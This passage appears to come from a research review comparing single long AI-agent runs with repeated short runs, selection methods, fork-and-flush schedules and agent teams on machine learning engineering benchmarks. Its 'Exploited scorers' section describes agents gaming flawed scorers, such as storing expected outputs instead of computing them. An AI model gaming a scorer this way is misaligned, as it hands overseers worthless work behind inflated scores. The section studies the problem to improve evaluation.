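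The problem is worst for consistent models, whose real scores vary little between runs. If the real scores vary by only 2 points and the errors still vary by 10, the best of four runs appears to gain 10.5 points but really gains 0.4. Anyone who reported the winner's validation score would wrongly conclude that splitting the budget helps a great deal. SEAR avoided this mistake by retesting its winners on fresh starting positions, where GPT-5.6 Sol's winners scored several points lower.

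An error that all runs share, such as a validation set that is too easy, raises every score equally and doesn't affect the choice. More validation data reduces the errors that differ between runs, but it takes time. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that few studies count selection or checking against the same budget as the attempts. If four 2-hour runs each need a 30-minute test at the end, they take ten hours in total instead of eight.

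### Tests that accept wrong answers

A pass-or-fail test can make two kinds of error. Suppose it accepts a share *r* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *rp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the harness picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct one is

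$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^k\big).$$

The second factor is the chance that the test accepts at least one answer, and *a*/*s* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise the second factor toward 1 but don't change *a*/*s*, so the chance of choosing a correct answer can't exceed *a*/*s*.

If a task has a success rate of 20% and its test accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, four attempts give a pass@4 of 59% and a 52% chance of submitting a correct answer. Sixteen attempts give a pass@16 of 97% but a 71% chance of submitting a correct answer, and further attempts will not raise that chance. On a harder task with a success rate of 2%, it cannot exceed 17%. Extra attempts on hard tasks therefore produce many accepted answers that are wrong.

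Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed a limit to what repeated sampling can achieve on short programming problems. They used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks to choose an answer and much more thorough tests to check it. Weaker models produced a larger share of programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

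Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct submission a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tried, even though they subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves. As the number of attempts grows, more of the newly accepted answers come from hard tasks, where accepted answers are more often wrong. This result depends on the penalty, because without one, extra attempts in Iyengar's formula eventually stop raising the chance of submitting a correct answer but never lower it.

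Iyengar analysed programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous finding because, although a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, it makes so few of them that most of its accepted programs are still correct. However, someone who has measured a test's reliability with one model can't assume the same reliability for another.

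Checks that reject correct answers do the most harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar used recorded runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified and a language model that judged each proposed fix. With one run per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting only the fixes that the judge rated at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there were no other runs to replace them. Iyengar's proposed method for setting the threshold uses no judge for one run, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

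Even the official tests on such benchmarks contain errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In their set of competitive programming problems, 35 of 122 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Proof checkers are the main exception, since a proof that passes is correct.

### Choosing without a scorer

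If nothing can rank the finished runs, the harness has to pick one at random, so the expected score is that of an average short run. The variance between runs then brings no gain, and one long run is better whenever extra time improves the average score.

In most real cases, the scorer is imperfect. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer MATH problems many times, then tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model, which is trained to rate answers. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears in one attempt out of a hundred, and the reward model did little better. Voting is also hard to apply to research tasks,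 where ten runs may produce ten different programs.

Asking several language models to judge the answers helps only if they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and a majority vote of nine judgements was no better than a single judgement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges disagreed more usefully, and using nine judgements instead of one added 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

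A selection method that works well on one benchmark can fail on another. Choosing the answer with the highest combined rating from many weak scorers scored 86% to 93% on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it scored about 43%, lower than a single judgement. A best-of-*k* gain on a benchmark with a reliable scorer may therefore not carry over to research questions without one.

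### Exploited scorers

An agent may also find a flaw in the scorer and get a high score for worthless work. For example, an agent asked to write a fast program might store the expected outputs instead of computing them. Choosing the run with the highest score favours that run over all those that did the task properly.

In a made-up case, one short run in twenty exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets 100 points, although its real value is zero. The other runs average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10.

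| Runs | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average reported best | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 19% | 67.7 | 49.1 |
| 16 | 56% | 85.8 | 29.8 |

Going from four runs to sixteen raises the reported score by 18 points and lowers the real value by 19. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest possible scores, however accurate the scorer is on lower-scoring answers.

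In the table, each added run increases the total budget. Splitting a fixed budget does not necessarily make exploits more likely. If an agent finds the flaw at a constant rate per hour, one 8-hour run and four 2-hour runs are equally likely to include an exploit, and a harness that keeps the best submission will choose it in both cases. Splitting increases the risk if finding the flaw depends on the approach an agent picks at the start, and reduces it if the flaw takes hours to find.

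Snell and colleagues saw scorers fail in both of these settings, though on mathematics questions instead of research tasks. They trained their first scorer on public data about another model's solutions, and taking the best of *N* answers was enough to exploit it. After they replaced it with a scorer trained on their own model's solutions, best-of-*N* showed no sign of exploitation on the easier questions. But beam search, which uses the scorer after every step to choose which partial solutions to continue, got worse on those questions as its budget grew. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. An agent that sees its score throughout a long run is also searching against the scorer step by step, so a long run may exploit a flaw that short runs would miss.

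## Direct comparisons on machine learning engineering tasks

Researchers have compared long runs with repeated attempts on three collections of machine learning engineering tasks. In 2024, with models now several generations old, repeated attempts did better. The 2026 results depend more on the task and on how the winning attempt is chosen. Long runs did clearly better on the largest tasks.

### Experts and agents on RE-Bench

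METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compared agents with people at equal time, not equal cost. Both got the same machines for tasks such as speeding up a GPU program or fine-tuning a small language model. Neev Parikh of METR discussed the results in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* The experts achieved little in their first two hours, while they were getting to know the problem, and then improved quickly. The agents made progress almost at once but later tended to get stuck in loops, so small time budgets suited them better. With eight hours, the experts were ahead. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two leading models of the time, ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts' eight-hour scores.

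The agents' eight hours were split into shorter runs, though. According to Parikh, sixteen fresh starts did "much, much better" than one eight-hour run for all of these models, although he gives no scores. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with 30-minute runs and o1-preview did better with 2-hour runs, but they also used different harnesses. Claude used METR's simple loop, while o1-preview used AIDE, which searches through a tree of candidate solutions. A tree search may make better use of two hours than a simple loop does, so the difference might not come from the models.

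Parikh blames the problems in long runs on short-sightedness, as the models had trouble planning far ahead and sustaining a coherent sequence of actions for long enough. Limited memory was apparently not the main problem. METR's harness shortened long outputs and saved the full versions to files, but the agents almost never opened them.

He also names two features of RE-Bench that make repetition a fair strategy. The agent can check its score at any time, and the harness can reset the environment completely between runs. A task with irreversible actions allows only one attempt, or very few. METR came to think that repetition suited one RE-Bench task too well and left it out of later reports. The task was to predict results from small experiments, and models often did well by picking lucky numbers and would not have thought to try others.

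### Totals beyond eight hours

RE-Bench results extend to 16, 32 and 64 hours, but nobody worked that long in one session. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, the human data consist of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. METR took the better of two experts' results for a 16-hour score and the best of four for a 32-hour score.

METR warns that the better of two people's results may not show how well one person would do with more time. It could underestimate that person, who would remember what had already failed, while two people working separately don't share that knowledge. It could also overestimate them, because the better result often comes from the more skilled person, and an average expert would not gain that skill by working another eight hours.

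The two-hour human scores are early readings from eight-hour attempts. METR had asked the experts for a good score at two hours and the best possible score at eight, and trying to do both may have lowered both scores.

METR built the agents' time totals from shorter runs. DeepSeek-R1's 1-hour score was the better of two 30-minute runs, its 2-hour score was the best of four, and so on. METR chose 30 minutes after experimenting a little and looking at other models' results. With a total of 16 hours per task, R1 matched an expert at the 28th percentile and scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 did with one hour. DeepSeek-V3 reached the 24th percentile with eight hours. METR chose the run length and harness separately for other models, so these results compare combinations of model, run length and harness rather than models under identical conditions.

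METR may also have had too few runs to estimate results for the longer time totals. It ran R1 at least seven times on each task and V3 five times, but an eight-hour total requires sixteen 30-minute runs. If those counts refer to 30-minute runs, the estimates for the longer totals must use some runs more than once, which biases the expected best result downwards.

With 64 hours in total, the top of the range, the best agents averaged about 0.6 on RE-Bench's normalised scale, while the experts averaged 0.64 with eight hours. A comparison at equal cost would have favoured the agents more than the comparison at equal time did. According to figures The Cognitive Revolution quotes from the original study, eight hours of agent work cost an average of $123 in tokens, about a fifteenth of what METR paid an expert. An agent could therefore have worked about 15 times as long for the same labour cost,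 though this excludes the cost of its GPUs.

### More attempts or more hours on MLE-bench

In October 2024, Chan and colleagues reported giving an agent more attempts in one experiment and more time in another. Both experiments used AIDE, which repeatedly prompts the model for improvements, and gave each run one GPU. The score is the benchmark's usual medal rate.

| Model | Attempts | Total hours per competition | Medal rate |
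|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | one of 24 hours | 24 | 16.9% |
| o1-preview | eight of 24 hours | 192 | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | one of 24 hours | 24 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | one of 100 hours | 100 | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | six of 24 hours | 144 | 17.0% |

The table doesn't compare repeated attempts with one long run on an equal time budget, so it doesn't show that repetition is better. Eight attempts doubled o1-preview's medal rate, but they used eight times as many hours as one attempt. GPT-4o gained only three points from four times the hours. Even the last two rows differ by 44 hours.

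The nearest fair comparison is between GPT-4o's 100-hour run and four of its 24-hour runs, which total 96 hours. Chan and colleagues plot the rate for four attempts without stating it, but the other figures give it a lower limit. Each additional attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before, so the rate for four attempts can't lie below a straight line between the rates for one and six:

$$8.7 + \tfrac{3}{5}\,(17.0 - 8.7) \approx 13.7.$$

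Four attempts therefore earned a medal in at least 13.7% and at most 17.0% of competitions, compared with 11.8% for the single long run.

This lead may be small. Chan and colleagues repeated most experiments three times, and two other three-run experiments with GPT-4o had standard errors of 1.0 and 2.0 points. A two-point advantage could therefore be noise, though a five-point advantage would be harder to explain as noise.

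The scoring also favours the four attempts, because pass@4 counts a medal if any of them earns one on the hidden test data. Within a run, AIDE has to choose a solution without seeing those results, and it sometimes replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. This could happen in the long run or in any of the four attempts, but pass@4 does not require a further choice among the four final solutions.

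Failed runs probably explain part of the gain from repetition. Only 54.9% of GPT-4o's 24-hour runs ended with a valid submission. If failures were independent, four runs would all fail 4% of the time. Repeating an unreliable agent mostly helps by raising the chance that at least one run produces a valid submission, and that benefit shrinks as models become more reliable.

### One day-long session or many shorter runs

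Much stronger models gave a different result on the same benchmark. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared a single 24-hour session with the best of several shorter runs on 29 MLE-bench competitions, mainly using GLM-5.2, an open model. In the long session, the harness prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Each shorter run had a six-hour limit, and the researchers combined as many as fit into 24 hours of working time.

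They scored each approach in two ways. The first used the submission with the best validation score that the agent had reported, and the second used whichever submission did best on the hidden test. The figures are percentiles, the share of human entries that the agent beat:

| Choice of submission | One 24-hour session | Best of several shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent's validation score | 69.3 | 64.2 |
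| By the hidden test score | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Loss from choosing by validation | 1.9 | 6.8 |

When the final result is selected by validation score, the long session leads by 5.1 percentile points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.0), and its medal rate is 11.9 percentage points higher. The percentiles are practically equal when the hidden test score is used for selection instead. The shorter runs therefore produced results just as good, but the harness often failed to pick them.

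Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent in one session usually tests all its solutions on the same part of the data, so their scores are comparable. In separate runs, each agent sets aside its own validation data, so a score of 0.91 on an easy set may belong to a worse solution than a score of 0.89 on a hard one.

An experiment with a total budget of 12 hours fits this explanation. When all the runs started from the same simple solution with a fixed validation set, the loss from choosing a submission fell from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the best hidden test score also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, perhaps because the common starting point made the runs less varied. The submission the harness chose scored slightly lower, at 61.2 instead of 62.6.

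Results with other models were mostly similar. By validation score, the long session led by 9.4 percentile points with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4.5 with Kimi K3, while DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no clear difference between the two approaches. With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the models, the shorter runs led by 4.0 points, although the long session still won more medals. Gemma may be less able to manage a long session, or it may lose important details when the harness compresses its history to fit a smaller context window. A test with GLM-5.2 only weakly supports the second explanation. Shrinking its window from a million tokens to 64,000 lowered the medal rate from 57.5% to 50.0% on ten competitions, but the intervals overlapped widely.

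The shorter runs and the long session differed in more than length. An agent in a shorter run could make only one full training run, even if it had hours left, while an agent in the long session could train as many models as it liked. The long session also had extra tools for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and managing background jobs. Giving the shorter runs the time and background-job tools raised their average by 1.4 points, which is within the noise, so those tools probably explain little of the difference in results. The limit of one training run could matter more, because it prevents an agent in a shorter run from improving a solution that already works.

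### How long each short run should be

Brilliantov and colleagues also varied the time limit on the shorter runs, with GLM-5.2 and a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single run scored higher with every increase in its limit, up to 12 hours. They then filled a six-hour budget with as many runs as would fit and took the best score. This best-of-*k* score also rose with the limit, but levelled off at about three hours per run.

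When runs were limited to less than three hours, fewer and longer runs were better, even when the harness could keep the best one. Above three hours, the improvement in each run roughly balanced the disadvantage of having fewer attempts. The plateau may also have occurred because raising the limit has little effect when agents do not reach it. Agents with a 12-hour limit usually finished much sooner, which is the only reason their runs fit into a six-hour budget.

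In another of their experiments, agents with different total time budgets had clearly different scores at the same hour, although their instructions were otherwise almost identical. The agents seem to plan their work around the time they expect to have, so a score at hour six of a 24-hour run is a poor substitute for the score from a six-hour run.

Running several long sessions side by side did not help much either. On 14 of the harder competitions, three 24-hour sessions shared one single-GPU machine, so they used the same machine time as one session but three times the agent-hours. The best hidden test score rose from 69.3 to 71.8. When submissions were chosen by validation score, the percentile rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, and the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. Neither change is statistically clear.

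Token costs also differ when the hours are equal, because a long session resends its growing history to the model at every step. With GLM-5.2, a 24-hour session cost about $12 in tokens, compared with $2 for a harness that regularly starts fresh conversations. Renting the GPU for a day cost between $24 and $85, more than the tokens in either case.

### Halves and quarters on Infrathon

Infrathon offers the cleanest test of splitting among these studies. Hu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks each. For every task and model, they compared one full-length run with two half-length runs and four quarter-length runs, with the same total GPU-hours for each option. The short runs were actually carried out with their own deadlines, and the harness kept agents working if they tried to stop early.

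The best program is also easier to identify than on MLE-bench. When an agent submits a program, a judge runs private tests and returns the score. Each option's result is the best score from any of its runs, so the harness doesn't have to compare validation scores from different data.

The tasks come in three sizes: operator, module and system. An operator is a single computation or data transfer, such as moving blocks of a model's stored context between a GPU and other memory. A module is one component of a fixed pipeline, such as the step that updates a model during training. On system tasks, the agent works on a whole process, either training an image generator from two teacher models or producing text with the language model LLaDA. Full-length runs lasted 12 hours on operator tasks and 24 hours on module and system tasks.

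| Task level | Short runs | Comparisons won by the long run | Best of four as a share of the long run's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | two of 6 hours, four of 3 hours | 2 of 4 | 102.6% |
| Modules | two of 12 hours, four of 6 hours | 3 of 4 | 96.9% |
| Systems | two of 12 hours, four of 6 hours | 4 of 4 | 77.3% |

The long run scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons across the three levels. The last column is the geometric mean of the ratios for two tasks and two models, so a doubling and a halving cancel out. On systems, the long run scored about 29% more than the best of four short runs. The best of two short runs followed the same pattern across the levels.

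How quickly the runs improved helps explain the difference. In Infrathon's main experiment, with six models and 25 tasks, a typical system run took 40.8% of its budget, or almost ten hours, to reach 90% of its final score. A quarter-length run ends after six hours. Operator runs typically reached the same point after about three hours, just as a quarter-length run ends. Module runs took less than three of the six hours available. Splitting therefore lowered scores most on the tasks where a short run ended well before the main improvements. By the break-even rule, the extra hours on systems raised the score by more than the short runs gained from variance.

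However, the percentages are not directly comparable between levels. The score for KVzip, one of the module tasks, is the quality of a model's answers after the agent's program discards part of the model's stored context, relative to the quality with nothing discarded. This score can't rise far above 100, so even a clearly better solution changes it only slightly. Training speed and text generation speed have no such ceiling, and a good idea can raise them greatly.

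On KVzip, both models' long runs trailed the better of two half-length runs at 12 hours. Claude's long run overtook it 40 minutes later, and Astra's after a further 1.9 hours. In four of the 12 comparisons, the short runs were ahead when they finished and the long run passed them later. In those cases, someone with several machines and a close deadline would have done better with the short runs, even though the long run got a better result from the same GPU-hours.

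### A small number of runs

Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Claude did better with the long run on three tasks and with short runs on the other three, which were both operator tasks and one module task, which was to speed up the training of a small Qwen model. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because if the three wins for short runs had fallen at random among the 12 comparisons, all three would belong to the same model 18% of the time. The models also used different harnesses, Claude Code for Claude and Codex for Astra.

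Each comparison sets one long run against one group of short runs. Of the experiment's 84 runs, 12 are long, one for each combination of task and model. A single run doesn't show how much results vary between runs. On the power-grid benchmark described earlier, four runs of the same model improved on the published result by 29% to 65%. If long runs vary that much here, one could beat or lose to the short runs by chance.

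Nine wins out of 12 are not decisive either. If every comparison were a coin toss, one side or the other would win at least nine about 15% of the time. The result for systems is more convincing, because the long run won all four comparisons and had a large average lead, but it comes from only two tasks. Repeating the long runs three or four times would make the evidence much stronger and show whether Claude really differs from Astra.

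### Gains in the second half

The main experiment also has only one run per task and model, but its 150 runs make it better suited to measuring how often long runs keep improving. In 135 of them, the agent raised its best score in the second half of the budget, usually by a small amount. Among runs that already had a positive score at the halfway point, the median gain was 3.05%, and 33 gained more than 10%.

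A 3% gain does not necessarily justify the second half of a run, because the same time could go to another half-length run. Under the normal model, continuing for a 3% gain is better only if half-length runs have a standard deviation below about 5.4% of their average score. The average gain is probably higher than the median, since some runs improved a lot, but the calculation shows why short runs can do better even when late gains are frequent. Claude's median late gain of 2.5% was nearly the same as Astra's 2.4%, although only Claude did better with short runs on some tasks.

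Some of the larger gains came after long periods without improvement. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without one, and in 29 of these the new score was more than 1% higher. On a task about compressing the stored context of video generators, Qwen 3.8 Flash's best score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours, then rose to 8.58.

Claude's run on the same task shows how much improvement can accumulate in a long run. Its first valid solution, a simple method that stored each number in four bits, scored 5.80, below the human-designed method's 6.82. Its next submission combined clustering with a mathematical transform and more efficient coding, and scored 14.07. Claude then tuned the precision, replaced the program's rounding method, and compressed the remaining bookkeeping data, reaching 28.45 by the 22nd submission. Several of these changes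 refine parts of the previous version, so a fresh run would have to rebuild that version before it could make them.

Gains late in a run also depend on the harness. On one of the operator tasks in the split comparison, Astra declared its long run finished with a score of 219. The harness prompted it to continue, and the score rose to 235. Without that prompt, the long run's score in the comparison would have been about 7% lower.

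### Rankings at different times

The leading model changed during the runs. Hu and colleagues rank the six models on each task and convert the average rank into a score, where 100 means first place on every task and 0 means last place on every one. After a quarter of the budget, Astra led Claude by 84.0 to 79.2. At the halfway point, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models stayed the same at every later point they checked. Claude finished with 91.2 and Astra with 75.2.

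The order on individual tasks took longer to settle. Three of the 25 tasks had a different leader at the halfway point than at the end, and two still did at the three-quarter point. A tester who stopped every run after six hours or less would have named Astra the best model overall. But these results, again, were taken partway through runs with a longer deadline.

These rankings seem to conflict with the split comparison, where Claude, the model that pulled ahead over time, was also the one that sometimes did better with short runs. But the rankings compare different models at the same hour, while the split comparison compares a model's long run with its own short runs. Claude can overtake Astra in long runs and still do better with repeated short runs than with one long run, if its short runs vary enough. The split comparison also covers only six of the 25 tasks, so the apparent conflict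 may come from the choice of tasks.

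## Schedules that combine fresh starts with accumulated work

A harness can also mix the two approaches by starting several runs, keeping the best one, and later starting several more from the files that run produced. Cai and colleagues treat one long run, which never branches, and best-of-*k*, which branches once at the start, as the two ends of a range. Schedules in between keep some of what a long run accumulates and discard the rest, so researchers can use them to find out which parts of a long run help the agent and which hold it back.

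### Fork-and-flush

Cai and colleagues call their schedule fork-and-flush. To fork is to start several runs from copies of the same files, and to flush is to clear the conversation history. With a budget of $100 in tokens, the schedule goes roughly like this:

1. Four agents start from empty workspaces with $6 each. The harness keeps the one with the highest score, the leader.
2. The leader works alone until total spending reaches $33.
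3. The harness copies the leader's files into four new runs, each with an empty context and $6 to spend. The best of the four becomes the new leader.
4. The new leader works alone until spending reaches $66. The harness then repeats step 3, and the last leader spends what remains.

The twelve short branches cost $72 in total, and $54 of that goes to branches the harness discards. The surviving line of work gets about $46, compared with $100 for a single run and $25 for each run in best-of-four.

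The 13 test tasks include packing shapes into a rectangle, scheduling jobs on machines, breaking codes, locating a source of groundwater pollution and the small-classifier task. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra for eleven tasks and GPT-5.5 for the other two. Cai and colleagues rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run counts as 0 and the best as 1, then averaged over tasks. At equal token budgets, single runs averaged 0.47, best-of-four 0.54 and fork-and-flush 0.78. Fork-and-flush had the highest mean score on 12 of the 13 tasks, and its results varied less between repetitions.

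Early quitting and pacing can't explain this result, because the harness resumed any agent that stopped and gave agents no information about the size of their budget. Two other choices favoured fork-and-flush, or at least made its lead harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues set each budget at about the point where single runs level off, where a long run gains least from continuing. They also counted only model tokens towards the budget, not the time spent running the agents' own programs and training jobs. These took up most of the time on many tasks, so a comparison at equal hours might come out differently.

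The rescaled average also hides how uneven the gains are across tasks. On order-add, where the agent searches for the best order of 1,000 elements, fork-and-flush averaged 49.5 and single runs averaged 24.6. On a network layout task, fork-and-flush averaged 72.8 and single runs averaged 72.6. The rescaled average gives both tasks the same weight.

The same experiment also compared one long run with four short ones. Best-of-four had the higher mean on nine tasks, the single run on three, and they tied on one. Most of these differences were small compared with fork-and-flush's lead.

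The exception to that lead was LWE-rec, a code-breaking task in which the agent tries to recover the secrets of 200 increasingly difficult puzzles. Single runs solved 155 on average, fork-and-flush 145 and best-of-four 141. Harder puzzles may need one long line of work, and fork-and-flush gives its surviving line less than half the budget.

Cai and colleagues first tried to fork only when a run had stopped improving. In 15 of 25 such runs, the budget ran out before they forked, because small improvements kept restarting the wait. Forking at fixed times worked better. One round of forking at the halfway point also beat single runs on all six tasks where they tried it, so the exact timing doesn't seem to matter much, though some of these averages come from only one or two runs.

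### Files and conversation history

Fork-and-flush changes two things at once, so Cai and colleagues ran each change alone on 11 of the tasks. In one version, a single agent kept its files but lost its conversation at the scheduled points. In the other, the harness started four branches that all kept the leader's conversation.

| Task | Single run | Clear context only | Fork only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
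| order-add (ordering 1,000 elements) | 24.6 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| AHC014 (programming contest) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| p150 (programming contest) | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| job-shop (scheduling) | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| LWE-rec (code-breaking) | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |
| Rescaled average, all 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

An agent that lost its conversation but kept its files did better on average than one that kept both. This suggests that, once the useful work is in the files, the old conversation often does more harm than good. But clearing the context without forking lowered the score on five of the 11 tasks, and much of the average gain came from order-add and p150. Forking without clearing the context was more dependable, raising the score on every task except LWE-rec.

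The two changes probably work well together because a fresh context makes the next attempt less predictable. Some fresh agents will go in a worse direction. With four agents, the harness can keep one that went in a better direction, but with only one, it is left with whatever that agent tried. AHC014 is the clearest case, since neither change helped there until Cai and colleagues combined them.

Asking for a new approach had no such effect. In each later round, two of the four branches were told to try an approach fundamentally different from the current one. Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds, close to the half expected by chance.

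The ablation provides less evidence about the value of the files, because no version cleared them and kept the conversation. The nearest comparison is with best-of-four, where every run starts from nothing. It scored 0.54 on the full set of tasks, against 0.78 for fork-and-flush. Some of that gap must come from inherited files, but fork-and-flush also picks a winner three times instead of once.

Inherited files can be a poor starting point, too. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compares fresh attempts with attempts that continue from a saved state, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on five command-line tasks with a million tokens per trial. Three fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of 25 trials, while one attempt followed by up to two continuations from its saved states solved it in 6. One possible reason is that the harness had little information for choosing which state to return to, because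 these tasks are pass or fail. Fork-and-flush has a continuous score to guide that choice.

History can also help if the harness condenses it well. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares three ways of handling past attempts by how often a new attempt sets a best score. After the first tenth of a run, agents that saw a short digest of each past attempt set a new best 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the standard history and 9.7% for ordinary compaction, which summarises the old conversation. The digests took up no more room than the compacted history and covered 42 past attempts on average. So an agent may benefit from knowing what it has tried without rereading its earlier reasoning.

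How much a fresh context helps also depends on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, but clearing the context and providing a handover file did. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes these resets as "dead weight" on that model. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran for tens of hours and, despite compaction, often fell into idle loops after the first few hours. Hourly resets helped, and the agent was warned five minutes before each one so that it could update its notes.

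These resets mainly keep an agent working, whereas Cai and colleagues want to change what it works on. A newer model that no longer loses its way in a long conversation might still stick to its first idea.

### Do runs stay near their first ideas?

Cai and colleagues think single runs level off because each one settles into an "idea basin", a group of similar solutions that it refines for the rest of its budget. Eight runs of the same agent on one contest problem finished with scores from 68 to 100, and the gaps stayed wide however much more budget the agents used. A run's early course can therefore affect its score for a long time, but this isn't evidence that its ideas stayed the same, because a run could also stay behind by trying many different ideas and carrying them out badly.

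To compare the ideas behind the solutions, they mapped the solutions for five tasks. A language model first rewrote each submitted program as a plain description of its method, which removed clues such as variable names. The model then took three descriptions at a time and ranked the pairs by similarity. An algorithm used thousands of these rankings to place the solutions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Solutions from the same run were mostly near each other.

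On the packing task, three of four fresh branches stayed close to where they started. The fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step in a single run, and the harness selected it. That run finished at 93.9, against a median of 84.6 for single runs.

The maps match the model's judgments fairly well. They correctly predicted 85% of the judgments that Cai and colleagues had held back, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for a rule that knew only which run each solution came from. But the model itself could be wrong about which methods are alike. The same model wrote the descriptions and compared them, and the study reports no comparison with human judgments. The distances also depend on how the map is drawn. A second way of drawing it shrank the jump from 43 typical steps to 10, although that was still more than twice the longest step in any single run.

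It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from leaving a basin. On job-shop, the basins overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them, yet fork-and-flush still scored higher than single runs. In some runs on other tasks, every branch stayed near the fork and the final score was still good. I therefore think the maps are decent evidence that many runs stay near where they started, but weaker evidence that fork-and-flush works by escaping basins.

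Other studies describe the same habit without maps. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent had a written list of directions to explore but kept returning to the kinds of change that had recently worked. Kirgis and colleagues required a minimum period of exploration after seeing agents commit to an approach too early in trial runs, but the agents in the main experiment still settled on unpromising approaches too quickly.

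Forking can help only if the branches turn out differently, which depends on how hard the task is for the model. Cai and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen model on logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Runs turned out alike when the puzzles were easy or far too hard. They differed most when the model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. Once a model can do a task easily, it would therefore gain less from forking on that task, but it might gain more from forking on a harder one.

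### Teams that share findings

Agents can also pass on their work while they are still running. The teams that Wang and colleagues tested have no manager or assigned roles. Each member has its own workspace and context, and can post notes or whole programs to the shared forum. Because members share their work, a whole team counts as one sample.

With a budget of 100 Qwen3.8-27B agents for 12 hours (six on one task), there are several ways to group them. Ten teams of ten, keeping the best team's result, beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran such a large team, by 8% to 30%. These are the results on four of the 12 tasks:

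| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Carleson Formalization | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Borden Source Inversion (groundwater) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU program) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

A single team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks, so sharing usually provides a benefit that repetition alone doesn't. In the normal model, a small team has a higher mean score than a single agent, and taking the best of ten teams still gives a useful gain from variance. One team of 100 gets no such gain because it is a single sample.

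Scores also fell on all four tasks when team size increased from 64 to 100 agents. Wang and colleagues blame copying. In one team of ten, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team, but it can pull everyone in a large team towards the same solution. The evidence is thin, however, because each task had only one or two runs with 100 agents. Those teams also saw a shortened list of forum posts, which may have made older ideas harder to find.

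Sharing helps little when no agent has made progress. On Kimi-Linear Decode, most agents score zero, and separate agents did better than teams at every budget in the table. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also gained less from sharing. With 100 agents, its teams were clearly ahead on only two or three of eight tasks, and several of the others were ties. These comparisons give teams and separate agents equal agent-hours, but agents in a team use more tokens.

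How agents share findings also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, less than the average team with a forum.

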